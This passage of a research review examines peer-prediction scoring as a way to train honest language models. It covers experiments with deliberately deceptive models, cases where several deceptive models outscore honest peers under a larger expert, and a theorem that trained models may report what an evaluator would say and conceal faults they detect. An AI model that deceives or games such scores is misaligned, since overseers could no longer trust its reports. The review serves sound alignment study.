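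Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. As in Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, the expected score depends on mutual information, which a model cannot raise by distorting its answer. The proof shows only that a model scores at least as well by being honest as by deviating, so it does not establish strict properness.

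Qiu and colleagues also claim in their theorem that no other equilibrium pays any agent more, but they prove this only for the participants. To make the scores more stable, they subtract the score of the prediction made without the source's answer once instead of three times, and acknowledge that honesty then no longer maximises the total payment. With this change, the combined payment to the source and the expert is twice the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives after seeing the source's answer. This is negative when everyone is honest, but zero if all participants always give the same stock answer. As in the original mechanism, a rewarded expert would prefer that outcome too. This problem does not arise in the experiments because the expert does not learn.

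A second theorem allows the models to start from different beliefs. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. For a question with four possible answers and mild disagreement, the formula can require about 720 of each, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

### Retraining a deceptive model

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used 120,000 pairs to train the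 damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on scores from a *model judge*, which grades each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that a very small model can help separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but it is a weaker test of the equilibrium theorem. Three of the four participants were honest, and their answers probably supplied most of the preferred examples that the damaged model learned from. That model did not have to learn by itself that honest answers score higher, while its peers were also learning to raise their scores.

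### Small experts against model judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores alone distinguish honest from deceptive answers by the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern was similar in tests with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

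The suggested explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself and has to rely on the source, so a deceptive source harms the prediction more and gets a lower score. A stronger expert learns less from any source, so honest and deceptive answers earn similar scores.

The advantage depends on the expert being small. The next table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was right, for four participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

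| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, right answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones, while a judge of the same size did better than any of the peer-prediction experts. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between score and correctness are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong, but that does not explain why the correlation turned negative.

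The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend that a payer who has some questions with known answers use them to choose an expert, but that choice may not suit other subjects.

### When several models deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. They varied the number of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive model scored worse than its honest peers, but when two or three models were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. The deceptive models had not coordinated, but they had received the same instruction, which was enough to make their answers useful for predicting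 one another.

An expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better. Its scores still favoured honesty when two of the four participants were deceptive. With three, the results were mixed, but a deceptive model would generally still have raised its own score by switching to honesty. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small expert and one family of participants. Qiu and colleagues call protection against collusion an open problem.

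*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's determinant rule instead. One model answers a question and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether the answer is right. The rule scores each judge by comparing its verdicts with the others' over a batch of questions. The method leaves the models' parameters unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of each judge's verdicts in the direction that raises its score.

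On a test of school and university subjects, the judges' majority vote was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for the best alternative method. On a set of hard science questions, it was right 22.5 percent of the time, up from 18.1 percent but below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options.

Chen and colleagues prove that the judges converge to honest reporting, but they assume that the judges start and stay close to it. The payments alone could not guarantee honest reporting, because the determinant rule pays the same if all judges swap "right" and "wrong". The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the models separately, but models trained on similar text may still share mistakes. The rule would then reward these mistakes as if they were information.

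### From the theorem to the trained model

Strict properness means that the honest report has the highest expected reward. This is enough to make an agent report honestly if it already wants the reward and can earn it each time it reports. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training is different. An auctioneer takes the bidders' aims as given and hands over the goods, whereas a developer uses rewards to shape a model's aims and then hopes the model will be honest once deployed, when it no longer receives rewards for honest answers.

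Training may not reach the best report. Damani and colleagues came close on one kind of question, but a calibration error of 0.10 remained in mathematics. Following a stated rule seems harder to learn than giving calibrated answers under one fixed reward. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at two thresholds, but the model did not apply other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. When trained on examples at four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule used in training.

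A model that earns the highest reward in training may still not be honest on new questions. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes on the training examples. One model could learn to report whether the code is correct, and another to report what the engineer would say. Both would earn the highest reward in training. They would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second model would call that code correct even if it had detected the fault.

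Friedl and colleagues prove that no reward based only on behaviour rules out the second model in such cases, even if the feedback in training is perfect. Their theorem assumes that the training method does not favour one model over another that does equally well. It shows that the dishonest model is possible, but not how likely it is. A real training method may favour one of the two, and developers might also be able to examine a model's internal workings.

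Damani and colleagues trained a model whose confidence was far better calibrated on unfamiliar datasets than after ordinary training, but its calibration error was still higher there (0.21) than on familiar data (0.03). The unfamiliar datasets all had known answers, so these results do not show whether the model would be well calibrated on questions that no human can check.

The conclusion is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every model capable enough to earn the highest reward in all circumstances will reproduce the evaluator's opinion instead of its own. The proof concerns an evaluator that rewards whatever it thinks is most likely true, so it does not apply directly to peer prediction. But peer scores can also be predictably wrong. Qiu and colleagues' larger expert rewarded deception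 once half the participants were deceptive, and a model trained on those scores would have had an incentive to deceive.
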